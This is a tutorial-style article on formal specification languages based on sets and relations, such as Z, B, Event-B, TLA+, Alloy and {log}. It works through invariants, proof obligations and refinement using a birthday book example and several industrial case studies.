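# Verifying software and autonomous systems with specification languages based on sets and relations

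## Describing a system with sets and relations

A formal specification language is a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, which engineers use to write a specification, a description of what a computer system may do. They write the specification to reason about the system, usually before the code exists. The languages Z, VDM, B, Event-B, TLA+, Alloy and {log} (pronounced "setlog") all build specifications from sets, relations and logic. Engineers have used these languages on transaction software for banks, network protocols and driverless metro trains.

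Typically, a user writes the specification, states a property the system should have, and gives both to a solver. A solver is a program that decides whether any values make a formula true, or searches for such values. How conclusive the answer is depends on the kind of solver.

### Sets, pairs and relations

A set is a collection of distinct things in no particular order, such as {Ana, Ben}. The formula x ∈ S means that x belongs to S, S ⊆ T means that everything in S is also in T, S ∪ T is the set of everything in either, and {} is the empty set. Order matters in an ordered pair such as (Ana, Sales). A relation is a set of ordered pairs, or of longer tuples, so an ordinary database table is a relation. The table below shows two relations, modelled on an example in *Alloy* (2019), an article by Daniel Jackson, who designed the Alloy language.

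| dept (person, department) | manager (department, person) |
|---|---|
| (Ana, Sales) | (Sales, Ben) |
| (Ben, Sales) | (Repairs, Dora) |
| (Chloe, Repairs) | (Legal, Dora) |

The domain of a relation is the set of first elements in its pairs, and the range is the set of second elements. For example, dom(dept) = {Ana, Ben, Chloe} and ran(dept) = {Sales, Repairs}. A function is a relation that pairs each first element with at most one second element. Both dept and manager are functions. The converse of manager, which reverses each pair, is not a function because Dora runs two departments.

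Composition chains two relations together. Following dept and then manager takes each person to the head of their department, which gives {(Ana, Ben), (Ben, Ben), (Chloe, Dora)}. Z users write the overriding operator as ⊕. The expression dept ⊕ {(Ana, Repairs)} replaces Ana's existing pair with the new one, whereas dept ∪ {(Ana, Repairs)} keeps both.

Dora has no department, so "the department of Dora" has no value, and a formula that mentions it can cause problems. Anyone writing in B or Z must prove that they never apply a function outside its domain. In {log}, applying a function is itself a formula (Cristiá, Capozucca and Rossi, 2025, *{log}*), and for Dora that formula is false for every department. Alloy avoids the problem by treating every value as a relation. A set is a relation with one column, and the department of Dora is the empty set.

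### States, operations and invariants

A state machine describes a system by its state variables, its initial states and the operations that change them. Let dept and manager be the state variables, let the table above be the initial state, and let there be one operation, which moves person p to department d. A prime marks the value of a variable afterwards:

Transfer(p, d): p ∈ dom(dept) ∧ d ∈ dom(manager) ∧ dept′ = dept ⊕ {(p, d)} ∧ manager′ = manager

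The symbol ∧ means "and". The first two parts say that the operation may happen only if p already has a department and d has a manager. The last two parts define the new state, without specifying how a computer should carry out the change.

An operation is a relation between the state before it and the state after it. In *A High-Level View of TLA+*, Lamport describes a whole system with two formulas, an initial condition and a next-state relation. A possible run, which he calls a behaviour, is any sequence of states in which the first state satisfies the initial condition and every step satisfies the next-state relation.

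An invariant is a property meant to hold in every reachable state. The staff records should have at least two: dept is a function (nobody works in two departments), and ran(dept) ⊆ dom(manager) (every department with staff has a manager). Engineers check invariants more than any other kind of property, but invariants don't detect a system's failure to act. A system that never transfers anybody satisfies both of these. Lamport separates errors of commission, where the system does something wrong, from errors of omission, where it fails to do something. To catch errors of omission, an engineer must add a fairness condition, which requires certain steps to happen eventually, and then check a property such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Lamport adds that a TLA+ property must hold for every behaviour, so TLA+ cannot express the claim that 99% of behaviours end correctly.

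### Testing some runs and proving a property of all

Suppose Transfer used ∪ instead of ⊕. A tester who moved Ana to Sales, where she already works, would see nothing wrong, because adding an existing pair changes nothing. Moving her to Repairs would give her two departments and break the first invariant. Four people and three departments allow twelve possible pairs, so dept has 2¹² = 4,096 possible values, of which 256 are functions. A tester could still check them all. With twenty people and ten departments there are 2²⁰⁰ values, about 10⁶⁰, and no test suite covers a noticeable share of them.

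Abrial (2018), in *On B and Event-B*, makes the same point with a few lines of C. His program goes through an array of five colours and prints the positions of one colour. When it looks for white, it correctly prints 2 and 4. When it looks for black, it prints 0, 1, 3 and 5, although the last position in the array is 4. The loop runs one step too far, and the next cell in memory happened to hold a 0, the code for black. If that cell had held any number other than 0 or 1, both runs would have looked correct even though the program still contained the error.

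A proof covers all cases in one argument, and the proof for the correct Transfer is short. Overriding removes every pair that begins with p before adding one, and it leaves everyone else's pairs unchanged, so if dept was a function before, it is still a function afterward. Since the initial state satisfies the invariant and the only operation preserves it, the invariant holds in every reachable state, for any number of people.

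Solvers usually arrive at such proofs from the opposite direction. A formula is satisfiable if at least one choice of values makes it true. To prove a property, the solver takes its negation and looks for values that satisfy that. If there are none, the property holds for all values. For an invariant Inv and an operation Op, the formula to refute is

Inv ∧ Op ∧ ¬Inv′

that is, the invariant holds, the operation happens, and the invariant fails afterwards. With the faulty ∪ this formula is satisfiable: take dept = {(Ana, Sales)}, p = Ana and d = Repairs, with managers for both departments. Those values are a counterexample, and they tell the author where to look. With ⊕ the formula is unsatisfiable, which completes the proof. Cristiá and colleagues illustrate the method with a fact about minimums: if A ⊆ B, then the smallest number in B is no larger than the smallest in A. They give {log}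 the negation, it answers "no", and the fact holds for all finite sets of integers that have a minimum.

All this relies on the solver being sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. A sound solver may still run out of time or stop without an answer. It may also prove the wrong property, if that is what the author stated. Jackson, citing the architect Christopher Alexander, thinks designs fail mostly because nobody knew the requirement, and less often because they violate one that somebody wrote down.

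### Seven languages

Jean-Raymond Abrial (1938–2025), a French engineer, originated Z, B and Event-B. He had earlier set out the idea behind them in "Data Semantics", a 1974 paper on databases that treated the state of a system as a collection of relations over object identities. *Beyond Objects* (2026) traces the later entity-relationship model of databases back to this work. Abrial described the three languages as related formalisms to which he was "by no means the only contributor".

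Z describes a system precisely in the notation of set theory and logic. It was first developed in France and took its best-known form at Oxford, where Abrial arrived in 1979 at the invitation of the computer scientist Tony Hoare. Its large trial was on CICS, an IBM transaction system of well over half a million lines. Oxford and IBM specified parts of CICS in Z between the early 1980s and 1993. Jones and Thomas (2020), in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, report good evidence that the method helped find errors earlier. They also report that participants at a 2011 reunion found little trace of Z still in use at the IBM laboratory, which two people close to the project attributed to supporters moving on and less sympathetic managers taking over. Mike Spivey wrote Z's first tool, a type checker, and an international standard followed in 2002.

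Researchers at IBM's Vienna laboratory developed one part of VDM, the Vienna Development Method, in the 1970s to define the meaning of programming languages. Its use for developing programs in general began at IBM's laboratory in Hursley, England. Cliff Jones, who wrote the first book on that second use, shared an office with Abrial at Oxford, where Jones wrote VDM specifications while Abrial experimented with what became Z. Today's VDM users work in the tools VDMJ and VDM-VSCode, which generate proof obligations, the formulas that must be proved for a specification to be consistent. *Further Progress Towards Operation Proof Obligation Generation for VDM* (2026) describes a recent addition to these tools.

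B users turn a specification into code by starting with an abstract machine and replacing it step by step with more detailed ones. At each refinement, they prove that the properties carry over. The main tool is Atelier B. According to the obituary of Abrial in BCS-FACS's *FACS FACTS* (2025), a newsletter for formal-methods researchers, the Paris transport operator adopted B for the critical components of its driverless metro line 14. B is still used mainly for trains. Abrial conceded in 2018 that it had spread poorly elsewhere, because other industries called it too expensive and too hard to introduce.

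Event-B began in 1996 as an extension of B to distributed systems, and Abrial presented it in full in a 2010 book. It models entire systems, including the software's environment. Its operations are called events, it has no loops or other programming constructs, and modelers may add new events during refinement. This makes its proof obligations simpler than B's but code generation harder. Its tool, Rodin, was developed during Abrial's time at ETH Zurich from 2004 to 2009.

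The American computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced his language TLA+ in 1999 for systems whose parts run at the same time, often on different machines. In *My TLA+ Home Page*, Lamport writes that its purpose is to remove fundamental design errors, which are hard to find and expensive to correct in code. Most engineers use it with TLC, a model checker (a program that systematically explores states). A separate tool, TLAPS, checks proofs. The TLA+ Foundation now looks after the language.

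Jackson's group at MIT developed Alloy in the late 1990s. The language's analysis tool is the Alloy Analyzer. In his lecture *The Alloyed Joys of Software Engineering Research*, Jackson (2017) traced Alloy to Oxford, the home of Z, and Pittsburgh, the home of the early model checker SMV. He contrasted the traditional aim of building a full model and analyzing it "to show no bugs" with his own aim of modeling one critical aspect and analyzing it "to find bugs".

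{log} started as a programming language in which sets and relations are basic values, and researchers in Rosario and Parma have developed it since around 2000. Its main tool is its solver. The same text serves as both a specification and a slow but working prototype. A later extension, modelled on B and Z, lets users write state machines and generates the proof obligations for them.

### Three kinds of check

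No algorithm can decide every formula of first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists" that these languages use. According to Jackson, ways to deal with this include restricting the language until such an algorithm exists, asking the user for help, and limiting the analysis. The approach differs from tool to tool.

Some tools prove formulas. Atelier B and Rodin try automatic provers first and leave the remaining proofs to the user, who may need considerable skill. {log} restricts the language and has decision procedures (algorithms that always end with the right yes or no) for several classes of set formulas. Jackson thought that such a restriction would severely limit a design language. {log}'s case studies suggest that much practical work can be done within it, though the solver will most likely run forever on a formula outside those classes. Jackson also complained that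 theorem provers give no counterexample when a property is false, but {log} does produce them.

Alloy searches a bounded space instead. The user sets a scope, the largest number of objects of each kind, and the Analyzer looks for a counterexample within it. With the faulty Transfer and a scope of one department, it would find none, since Ana has nowhere else to go. A scope of two departments exposes the mistake. Jackson justifies this approach with the small scope hypothesis, that most bugs have small counterexamples. Many case studies support the hypothesis, but it is not a theorem.

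TLC and ProB, a tool for B and Event-B, explore reachable states. They start from the initial states and apply every operation whose condition holds until they find no new states. The staff records have 27 reachable states, because three people can each be in any of three departments, and a computer visits them all instantly. When a system has many parts running in parallel, the exploration may never finish, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts.

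| Tool and language | Kind of check | What "no error found" means |
|---|---|---|
| Atelier B (B), Rodin (Event-B) | Proof, automatic or with the user's help | With every obligation proved, the invariants hold in all reachable states, whatever the size of the sets. An unproved obligation settles nothing. |
| {log} | Automatic proof | "Ok" for an invariant and an operation: no finite sets of any size give a counterexample. A timeout settles nothing. |
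| TLAPS (TLA+) | Checking a proof that the user wrote | The theorem holds for every behaviour of the specification. |
| Alloy Analyzer (Alloy) | Bounded search | No counterexample exists within the scope. A larger one may exist. |
| TLC (TLA+) | Exploring states | After a complete run, the invariant holds in every reachable state of the finite instance that the user chose. Larger instances remain open. |
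| ProB (B, Event-B) | Exploring states, searching for counterexamples | As for TLC if the exploration finishes. Otherwise the result covers only the states visited. |
| Type checker (Z) | None of the three | The expressions fit together. The operations may still break every invariant. |

Users often combine the methods. Event-B's provers leave some invariants unproved, and proving them by hand can be hard, so *Model Checking Event-B by Encoding into Alloy* (2008) first translates the specification into Alloy to look for a counterexample. *QuickCheck for VDM* (Battle and Ellyton, 2024) presents a tool that quickly sorts proof obligations into those that fail, with a counterexample, those that are probably provable, and those that need deeper analysis. A "probably provable" obligation still has to be proved, but finding a false one within seconds can save days of trying to prove it.

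## Writing the state, the invariants and the operations

A birthday book is a program that stores people's birthdays and lists who has a birthday on a given date. Mike Spivey used it to teach Z in *An introduction to Z and formal specifications* (1989) and again in his reference manual, *The Z Notation* (1992). Others have since rewritten it in B and {log}, so it is convenient for comparing the languages.

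### The birthday book in {log}

The state has two variables. Known is the set of names with a recorded birthday, and Birthday is a set of (name, date) pairs. There are two invariants: dom(Birthday) = Known, and Birthday is a function, so nobody has two birthdays. In the initial state both variables are empty. The operation addBirthday, slightly shortened from the version by Cristiá and colleagues, looks like this:

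```
addBirthday(Known, Birthday, N, D, Known_, Birthday_) :-
   ( N nin Known &
     un(Known, {N}, Known_) &
     un(Birthday, {[N,D]}, Birthday_)
   or
     N in Known &
     Known_ = Known & Birthday_ = Birthday ).
```

A final underscore marks a variable's value after the operation, as the prime did in Transfer. The word nin stands for ∉, [N,D] is an ordered pair, and un(A,B,C) means C = A ∪ B. The first branch adds a new person, and the second covers the error case, in which the name is already in the book and nothing changes. Spivey's introduction also specifies correct input first and adds the error reports later.

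The operation remind lists everyone whose birthday is today:

```
remind(Birthday, Today, Who) :-
   rres(Birthday, {Today}, M) & dom(M, Who).
```

Here rres keeps only the pairs whose second element is Today, and dom takes the names from them. The after-state variables don't appear, which in {log} means that the state stays the same.

### The same operation in B and Alloy

In B, addBirthday looks more like a program. This version simplifies the one in *From B Specifications to {log} Forgrams* (Cristiá, 2024), which shows the original beside its {log} translation. The original also returns a message, "ok" or "nameExists".

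```
addBirthday(n, d) =
  PRE n ∈ NAME ∧ d ∈ DATE
  THEN
    IF n ∉ known THEN
      known := known ∪ {n} ||
      birthday := birthday ∪ {n ↦ d}
    END
  END
```

The symbol := assigns a new value, || makes both assignments happen together, and n ↦ d is an ordered pair. Any variable without an assignment keeps its value, so the error case needs no text. An Event-B author would drop the IF and make n ∉ known the guard, the condition under which the event may happen. Entering an existing name would then either be a separate event or be impossible.

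In Alloy 6, the operation is a formula again:

```
sig Name, Date {}
var sig Known in Name {}
one sig Book { var birthday: Name -> Date }

pred addBirthday[n: Name, d: Date] {
  n not in Known implies {
    Known' = Known + n
    Book.birthday' = Book.birthday + n->d
  } else {
    Known' = Known
    Book.birthday' = Book.birthday
  }
}
```

The plus sign means union. The declaration Name -> Date allows any relation between names and dates. An author could write Name -> lone Date to permit at most one date per name, but Alloy would then impose that limit on every state. An operation that gave somebody two birthdays would have no next state, so a check of the invariant could never fail.

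### What to leave out, and what to declare

Known is redundant, since dom(Birthday) gives the same set. Cristiá keeps it because naming an important concept makes the specification easier to read, and the programmer doesn't have to store the set separately. However, every operation must keep the two variables consistent, and the first invariant is meant to catch any operation that updates only one.

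Dates have no structure in any of these versions. The author can still prove that nobody has two birthdays, but can't determine whether somebody born on 29 February gets a reminder in 2027 without adding a calendar.

{log} is untyped unless the user turns on its type checker, so a single set may mix numbers, names and pairs. With the checker on, the user declares Birthday as a relation from names to dates, and {log} reports an error before any proof begins if a pair has the date first. Scenarios then need type declarations too. Cristiá suggests turning the checker off once it has accepted the file, although an ill-typed input can then make a scenario fail for the wrong reason.

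In B, some conditions that look like type declarations include properties that must be proved. For example, birthday ∈ NAME ⇸ DATE means that birthday is a function that may leave some names without a date. Its type is only "relation between names and dates", so the author must prove that every operation keeps it a function. Similarly, the type of a natural number x is integer, and x ≥ 0 is a property to prove.

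Looking up a birthday, like looking up "the department of Dora", is undefined if the function has no value for that name. The B operation findBirthday returns birthday(name) and has the precondition name ∈ known. B requires a proof that name ∈ dom(birthday), which follows from the precondition and the invariant known = dom(birthday). Without the precondition, the proof fails, which alerts the author to the problem.

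{log} gives no such warning. For a person who isn't in the book, apply(Birthday, N, D) is false, as it was for Dora, and the lookup cannot happen. The negation "It is not the case that N's birthday is today" is therefore true both of people with another birthday and of people with none on record. An author who means only the first group must add N in Known. A second form, applyTo, doesn't assume that Birthday is a function and requires exactly one pair beginning with N. B and Z also require a proof that a divisor isn't zero, while {log} doesn't support division by a variable and raises an exception.

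### Three mistakes

Suppose someone later wants to include friends whose birthdays are not yet known. They add the invariant dom(Birthday) ⊂ Known, where ⊂ means "is a subset of, but not equal to", but forget to delete dom(Birthday) = Known. No state satisfies both invariants, so the formula to refute, Inv ∧ Op ∧ ¬Inv′, is unsatisfiable whatever the operation does. Every operation then passes the solver's check, even one that adds a name without a date. Such a proof is vacuous because there are no cases to examine.

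{log} therefore also generates formulas that should be satisfiable. For each invariant, it checks that an initial state satisfies it. For each operation, it checks that the operation can happen and that it can change the state if it is meant to. Here, the empty book violates the new invariant because {} is not a proper subset of itself, so the checks reveal the contradiction.

{log} runs these checks one at a time, so they can miss contradictions. If a specification allows several initial states, two contradictory invariants may each hold in a different one. An operation that requires N ∉ Known and N ∈ dom(Birthday) also passes, although the invariants rule out every state in which it could happen. To catch both problems, the author can use {log} to look for an initial state that satisfies all the invariants and then, for each operation, a state that satisfies them and allows the operation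 to happen.

Another common mistake is forgetting to state which variables an operation leaves unchanged. Without Birthday_ = Birthday in the error case of addBirthday, the specification allows the birthday list to change to anything when a user enters an existing name. {log} finds a counterexample in which the list no longer matches Known.

The Z version relies even more on such a statement, because it has no line for known. A Z operation includes the invariant before and after, so the new value of known follows from the new value of birthday. The lecture notes *CSE503* (Notkin, 1999) use this to prove that known gains exactly the new name. The proof works if the operation requires that birthday′ = birthday ∪ {(name, date)}, but not if it requires only that (name, date) belongs to birthday′, since other people may then have been removed from the book.

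Some omissions in an operation's specification violate no invariant. For example, if addBirthday allowed any new function with the right domain, both invariants would hold even if Bob's birthday moved to another month. Catching this error requires a separate theorem stating that adding one person does not change anyone else's date.

The last mistake is to leave out the precondition N nin Known. Somebody can then add Alice with 24 May and again with 5 November, and Birthday stops being a function, just as dept did under the faulty Transfer. {log} returns a counterexample with two dates for the same name.

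But a counterexample doesn't always mean that the operation is wrong. When Cristiá used {log} to try to prove that the correct addBirthday keeps Birthday a function, without assuming the invariant dom(Birthday) = Known, it also produced a counterexample with two dates for one name. That counterexample started with an empty Known and a birthday already on record, which the invariant forbids. Adding the invariant as an assumption solved the problem without changing the operation.

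### Running scenarios on the specification

To animate a specification is to run it on chosen inputs before any real implementation exists. {log} has an environment for this called NEXT, in which the symbol >> means "then":

```
initial >> addBirthday(Name:alice, Date:may24)
        >> remind(Today:may24, Cards)
```

The result is Cards = {alice}. NEXT can also print the state and check chosen invariants after every step. It stops with an error if the specification doesn't determine the next state, which is another way to discover a forgotten "stays the same" condition. ProB does the same for B and Event-B.

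Inputs can also be left as variables. Cristiá adds two people to an empty book, with the variables N1 and N2 as their names, and {log} returns two answers. If the names differ, the book contains both. If they are equal, the second addition leaves the book unchanged and returns "nameExists". These two answers cover every pair of names, though only for this sequence of operations. {log} can also work backwards from a book with four people and list the books and inputs that could have led to it.

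A scenario may start from a state that its author typed in. If that state violates an invariant, the results mean little, so it's worth having {log} check that state against the invariants first.

Cristiá recommends running these prototypes with future users, because a misunderstood requirement costs far more to correct once the product is on the market. A user who sees the birthday book ignore a second date for Alice might ask how to correct a typing error. The book has no operation for that, and no proof about its invariants would reveal that one is missing.

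### From requirements to a specification

The specification of the birthday book starts from one sentence of requirements, while those of industrial systems start from documents with hundreds. Somebody has to decide what each sentence means, whether an engineer or a language model drafts the specification.

Engineers can use FRET, a free tool from NASA, to help with this step. They rewrite each requirement in FRETISH, a restricted English with fields for the component, its required response and, optionally, the mode of operation, the triggering condition and the timing. One requirement for a lung ventilator is "when off System shall after 15 minutes satisfy !resumeVentilation", where the exclamation mark means "not". FRET translates each sentence into temporal logic (logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually") and draws a diagram of what it means.

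*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reviews four projects that used FRET. For an aircraft engine controller, 14 requirements in ordinary English and 20 test cases became 42 FRETISH requirements, partly through discussions with the industrial partner, Collins Aerospace. The partners in that project and in one on a robotic arm said that the diagrams and structured sentences helped them think about their systems in new ways.

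Two of the projects went on to use Event-B, and their requirements ended up in different parts of the models. The ventilator team built its model from the requirements, so 27 of the 30 it modelled shaped events and only four became invariants (one did both). The inspection rover team added six requirements to a simple existing model of the route planner. Four became axioms about constants and two became invariants.

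FRETISH has no "for all" quantifier, so the engine team used a naming convention to stand for every sensor. Event-B has no built-in notion of time, so the ventilator model assumes a clock. FRET doesn't translate requirements into Event-B, so the teams did that by hand, and no tool checked that an event meant the same as the sentence it came from.

One way to catch misreadings is to tie every requirement to a check on the model. *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) describes a case where this exposed faults in the requirements themselves, which came from a published case study. The system was an arrival manager, software that schedules landings at an airport. An air traffic controller can move an aircraft to another time slot, put it on hold or block a slot.

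Vu's team wrote an abstract Event-B model and refined it ten times. They left out how the software predicts flight paths, so aircraft just appear in the landing sequence or disappear from it. They also counted time from the present moment, because an ever-increasing clock would have made the number of states infinite. The last refinement describes the screen pixel by pixel, and it took about as much work as all the earlier steps together. The model produced 755 proof obligations. Rodin proved 606 automatically, and the team proved the other 149 by hand.

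Those proofs concern the model's consistency. To compare the model with the requirements, the team wrote 39 validation obligations. Each names a requirement, a version of the model and a task, such as a proof, the replay of a scenario or a person's inspection of a diagram. Vu concedes that careful readers could have found some of the ambiguities without the obligations, but writing them forced the team to spell out what each requirement meant. The table gives some of the questions that came up.

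| Question | How it came up | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does "AMAN", the system's name, include the screen or only the automatic scheduler? | Writing the obligations | The team assumed that the screen keeps working when the scheduler fails. |
| Can an automatic update interrupt the controller? | Writing the obligations | No. The authors of the case study revised their document to say so. |
| Are the "landing sequence" and the "arrival sequence" different things? | Writing the obligations | No. The authors removed the inconsistency. |
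| Does an aircraft on hold keep its landing time? | An obligation failed | Yes, judging by a figure in the document. The team withdrew the obligation. |
| Does a figure in the document show clock time or minutes from now? | Comparing it with a clickable prototype | Clock time. The team had assumed minutes from now. |

The most instructive error concerned blocked slots. According to the document, a controller cannot move an aircraft into a blocked slot, and the team turned this into the invariant that no blocked slot ever contains an aircraft. They couldn't prove it, and ProB then found a counterexample in which the controller blocks a slot that an aircraft already occupies. The team first wanted to forbid this, but according to another passage, the controller may do it and the scheduler moves the aircraft afterwards.

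The team weakened the invariant so that it applies only after the scheduler has dealt with newly blocked slots. They could prove this version, but it no longer covered the original requirement, because it permits anything in the meantime, including a controller moving an aircraft into a blocked slot. To rule that out, they used ProB to explore every state of a small version with two aircraft and draw a summary diagram, which contained no such move.

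The team also checked which events their replayed scenarios triggered. In the version that introduced blocked slots, no scenario put an aircraft on hold, so they added one that did.

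## Proving that every operation preserves the invariants

Scenarios cover only the runs somebody thought to try. To show that an invariant holds in every reachable state, engineers prove formulas about single steps. Let Init describe the initial states, Inv all the invariants together, and Op one operation. The symbol ⇒ means "implies".

| Proof obligation | Formula |
|---|---|
| The initial states satisfy the invariants | Init ⇒ Inv |
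| Each operation can occur | Op is true for some state and some inputs |
| Each operation preserves the invariants | Inv ∧ Op ⇒ Inv′ |

Proving Init ⇒ Inv, and Inv ∧ Op ⇒ Inv′ for every operation Op, shows by induction that the invariants always hold. They hold at the start and every operation preserves them, so they hold after any number of operations. A property that satisfies both conditions is called an inductive invariant. Some properties hold in every reachable state without being inductive, and much of the work in practice comes from these.

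{log} checks only that some initial state satisfies each invariant. That is enough for the birthday book, which has one initial state. If a specification has several initial states, its author should add Init ⇒ Inv as a separate theorem.

Checking that each operation can occur guards against vacuous proofs. If addBirthday required both N ∉ Known and N ∈ Known, it would preserve every invariant, even the invariant that the book is always empty.

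*pyeb* (Cataño, 2025) lists the proof obligations that the tool of the same name generates from Event-B models written in Python. The feasibility obligation requires an event's action to have at least one possible result whenever the event's guard holds, but none of the obligations requires the guard to hold in at least one state. An event that can never happen therefore satisfies them all. Running the model in ProB can expose such an event.

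### Two proofs for the birthday book

The proof that addBirthday preserves dom(Birthday) = Known has two cases. If N is already in Known, nothing changes. If N is new, then

```
dom(Birthday′) = dom(Birthday ∪ {(N, D)})
               = dom(Birthday) ∪ {N}
               = Known ∪ {N}
               = Known′
```

The first and last lines come from the definition of the operation. The second holds because the domain of a union is the union of the domains, and the third uses the invariant in the state before the operation. The operations findBirthday and remind do not change the state, and in the initial state both sides of the invariant are empty. The invariant therefore holds in every reachable state.

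The other invariant says that Birthday is a function. {log} generates this obligation for it, where pfun means "is a function":

pfun(Birthday) ∧ addBirthday ⇒ pfun(Birthday′)

This is the proof that failed earlier although addBirthday is correct. In {log}'s counterexample, Name = n2 and Date = n0, where n0, n1 and n2 stand for arbitrary different values:

| Variable | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
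| Known | {} | {n2} |
| Birthday | {(n2, n1)} | {(n2, n1), (n2, n0)} |

Known is empty, so the precondition N ∉ Known holds and the operation adds a second date for n2. But the birthday book can never reach the state in the "before" column, because in that state Birthday contains a name that Known lacks. "Birthday is a function" is true in every reachable state, but it is not inductive by itself.

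The remedy is to add the domain invariant as a hypothesis:

dom(Birthday) = Known ∧ pfun(Birthday) ∧ addBirthday ⇒ pfun(Birthday′)

To see why this version holds, suppose that Birthday′ contained two pairs (x, y) and (x, z) with different dates. They can't both be old, because Birthday was a function, or both new, because the operation adds only one pair. One is therefore old and the other is (N, D), so x = N and N ∈ dom(Birthday). By the added hypothesis, N is then in Known, which contradicts the precondition. {log} proves this version immediately.

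A proof of one invariant can assume another as long as both are proved, because the induction then covers their conjunction. If nobody had proved dom(Birthday) = Known, the second proof would not establish that its invariant holds in the reachable states.

Cristiá and colleagues leave the other invariants out of each generated obligation because irrelevant hypotheses can slow a solver down a lot. If {log} finds a counterexample to an obligation, its findh command can search for invariants that contradict it, which are good candidates to add as hypotheses. The user has to insert them by hand, and {log} doesn't yet check that doing so is safe. Inserting a hypothesis that is not an invariant could make a faulty operation pass.

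For a small specification, the author can avoid the problem by stating both conditions as one invariant. When Cristiá did this for the birthday book, {log} proved or otherwise settled all seven obligations on the first attempt.

### Why a proof fails

| Cause | What the user sees | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is wrong | A counterexample that starts from a state the system can reach | Correct the operation or the invariant |
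| A hypothesis is missing | A counterexample that starts from a state the system cannot reach | Add an invariant that excludes that state |
| The prover is too weak | A timeout or an unproved goal, with no counterexample | Allow more time, change the settings, restate the formula or guide the proof by hand |

An invariant can be wrong because it is too strong. Cristiá gives the example of a savings bank where every balance must be greater than zero. Opening an account with a balance of zero violates this invariant, and the sensible correction is to allow zero.

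If a counterexample starts in a state that satisfies every stated invariant, the author has to work out whether the system can reach that state. If it can't, the author needs a new invariant that excludes the state. Finding one takes some understanding of why the system works.

A timeout gives the least information, since the obligation may be true or false. {log} users can retry the obligation with other settings, or try many combinations in parallel and take the first answer. Cristiá and colleagues report that some combination has always worked in reasonable time in their experiments. Changing the settings doesn't help with formulas outside the classes that {log} can decide.

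### A faulty rule in a security policy

In *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) used {log} to check the Chinese wall policy, which David Brewer and Michael Nash published in 1989. This security policy is meant for firms, such as consultancies, whose clients compete with each other. It groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A consultant who has read one bank's files may not read a rival bank's, but may read an oil company's.

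The specification has two main state variables. N records which files each consultant can read, and W records which files each can write to. Two of the invariants are:

- If a consultant can read two files from the same conflict-of-interest class, both belong to the same company.
- If a consultant can read one file and write to another, both belong to the same company, unless the file being read contains only sanitized information, which may circulate freely.

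One version of the read operation, wkRead, checks only the first rule, and {log} reported that it doesn't preserve the second. For example, a consultant has read nothing so far and may write to an oil company's file, and both invariants hold. The consultant then asks to read a bank's file, and wkRead allows it. The bank's secrets could now end up in the oil company's file, where a colleague who works for a rival bank might read them. The system can reach this state, so the operation itself is wrong.

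{log} proved that two corrected versions preserve the invariants. The first refuses the request, while the second grants it but withdraws the consultant's permission to write to other companies' files. The second is more convenient for a consultant who has finished with the oil company.

Another theorem is that a firm needs at least five consultants to read the files of five competing banks. Proving this required new invariants, so Capozucca and colleagues added a state variable that lists, for each class, which consultant reads which company's files. They then proved that each list is a function from consultants to companies and that the lists always agree with N. Since a function gives each consultant at most one company, the companies being read in a class can't outnumber the consultants.

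The last theorem is that confidential information never leaves its own company's files, however many consultants pass it on. The proof uses induction on the length of the chain of reads and writes, a method {log} does not support. Capozucca and colleagues wrote this proof in Coq, a proof assistant that checks proofs its users write. They entered the facts proved by {log} as axioms, so the theorem also depends on those axioms matching what {log} proved.

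### Refinement

Event-B authors usually begin with a simple model and add detail in steps. *An Automatically Verified Prototype of a Landing Gear System* (Cristiá and Rossi, 2021) describes Amel Mammar and Régine Laleau's specification of an aircraft's landing gear, which consists of eleven models. The first contains only the gears, and later ones add the doors and the hydraulic cylinders that move them. At each step, refinement obligations ensure that the properties proved so far still hold.

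The birthday book can serve as a small example. Suppose a programmer wants to store it as a numbered list with room for 1,000 entries. The new variables are k, the number of entries, and the functions names and dates, which give the name and the date at each position. A linking invariant (also called a gluing invariant) relates them to the old variables:

known = {names(i) | i ∈ 1..k}

birthday = {(names(i), dates(i)) | i ∈ 1..k}

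The old event could happen if n ∉ known. The new one can happen if k < 1000 and n is not among the names in the list. It writes n and d at position k + 1 and increases k by one.

Guard strengthening is the obligation to prove that the new guard implies the old one. If n is not in the list, then by the linking invariant it is not in known, so the old guard holds. The extra condition k < 1000 does not invalidate this proof, because it only further restricts when the event can occur.

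Simulation requires every step of the new event to match a step that the old event allows and to leave the linking invariant true. Here, the list gains exactly the pair (n, d), and the old event adds the same pair to birthday. If the programmer wrote the date at position k by mistake, the previous friend's date would change and the proof would fail.

Once these obligations are proved, the programmer knows that no name in the list has two dates and doesn't need to prove it again. When the old event has a parameter that the new one lacks, the author must supply a witness, a condition that determines the missing value, and prove that such a value exists. {log} has no structured support for refinement proofs.

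Most Event-B models run forever, but some processes have to stop. To prove that they do, the modeller chooses a variant, typically a whole number that can't fall below zero, and shows that certain events always decrease it. Those events can then happen only a limited number of times in a row.

Cataño uses Abrial's model of binary search, which looks for a value v in a sorted array f. The value lies somewhere between positions p and q, and r is the position to check next. In the abstract model, the event progress sets r to any natural number. A more detailed event, inc, refines it:

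```
inc:  when  f(r) < v
      then  p := r + 1
            r := any position from r + 1 to q
```

Every position from r + 1 to q is a natural number, so inc does only what progress allows. Feasibility requires at least one such position, and one exists because the array is sorted and v is greater than f(r), so v must lie to the right of r.

The distance q − p can serve as the variant. Since r is at least p, setting p to r + 1 shrinks the distance by at least one. A similar event moves q to the left when f(r) is too large, so the search can't continue forever. It also can't get stuck, since f(r) is always smaller than v, greater than v or equal to it, and in the last case the search has succeeded.

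### Rodin, Atelier B and the work left to the user

Rodin presents each obligation as a goal and a list of hypotheses. Proof rules replace the goal or a hypothesis with something simpler until nothing remains to prove. Event-B has more than 600 of these rules. *Encoding Event-B Proof Rules in Prolog* (Engels, Gruteser and Leuschel, 2026) illustrates the rules with a model of a Mars rover that must avoid excessive radiation.

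One invariant in that model limits radiation(rover), the radiation at the rover's position. For this expression to have a value, radiation must be a function and rover must be in its domain. The hypotheses say that radiation is a function defined on every position in a set called field, and that {rover} ⊆ field. The proof goes as follows:

1. Split the goal into its two parts.
2. Prove that radiation is a function, which follows from the first hypothesis.
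3. Replace dom(radiation) with field, so that the remaining goal is rover ∈ field.
4. Rewrite the hypothesis {rover} ⊆ field as rover ∈ field.
5. Finish, since the goal is now one of the hypotheses.

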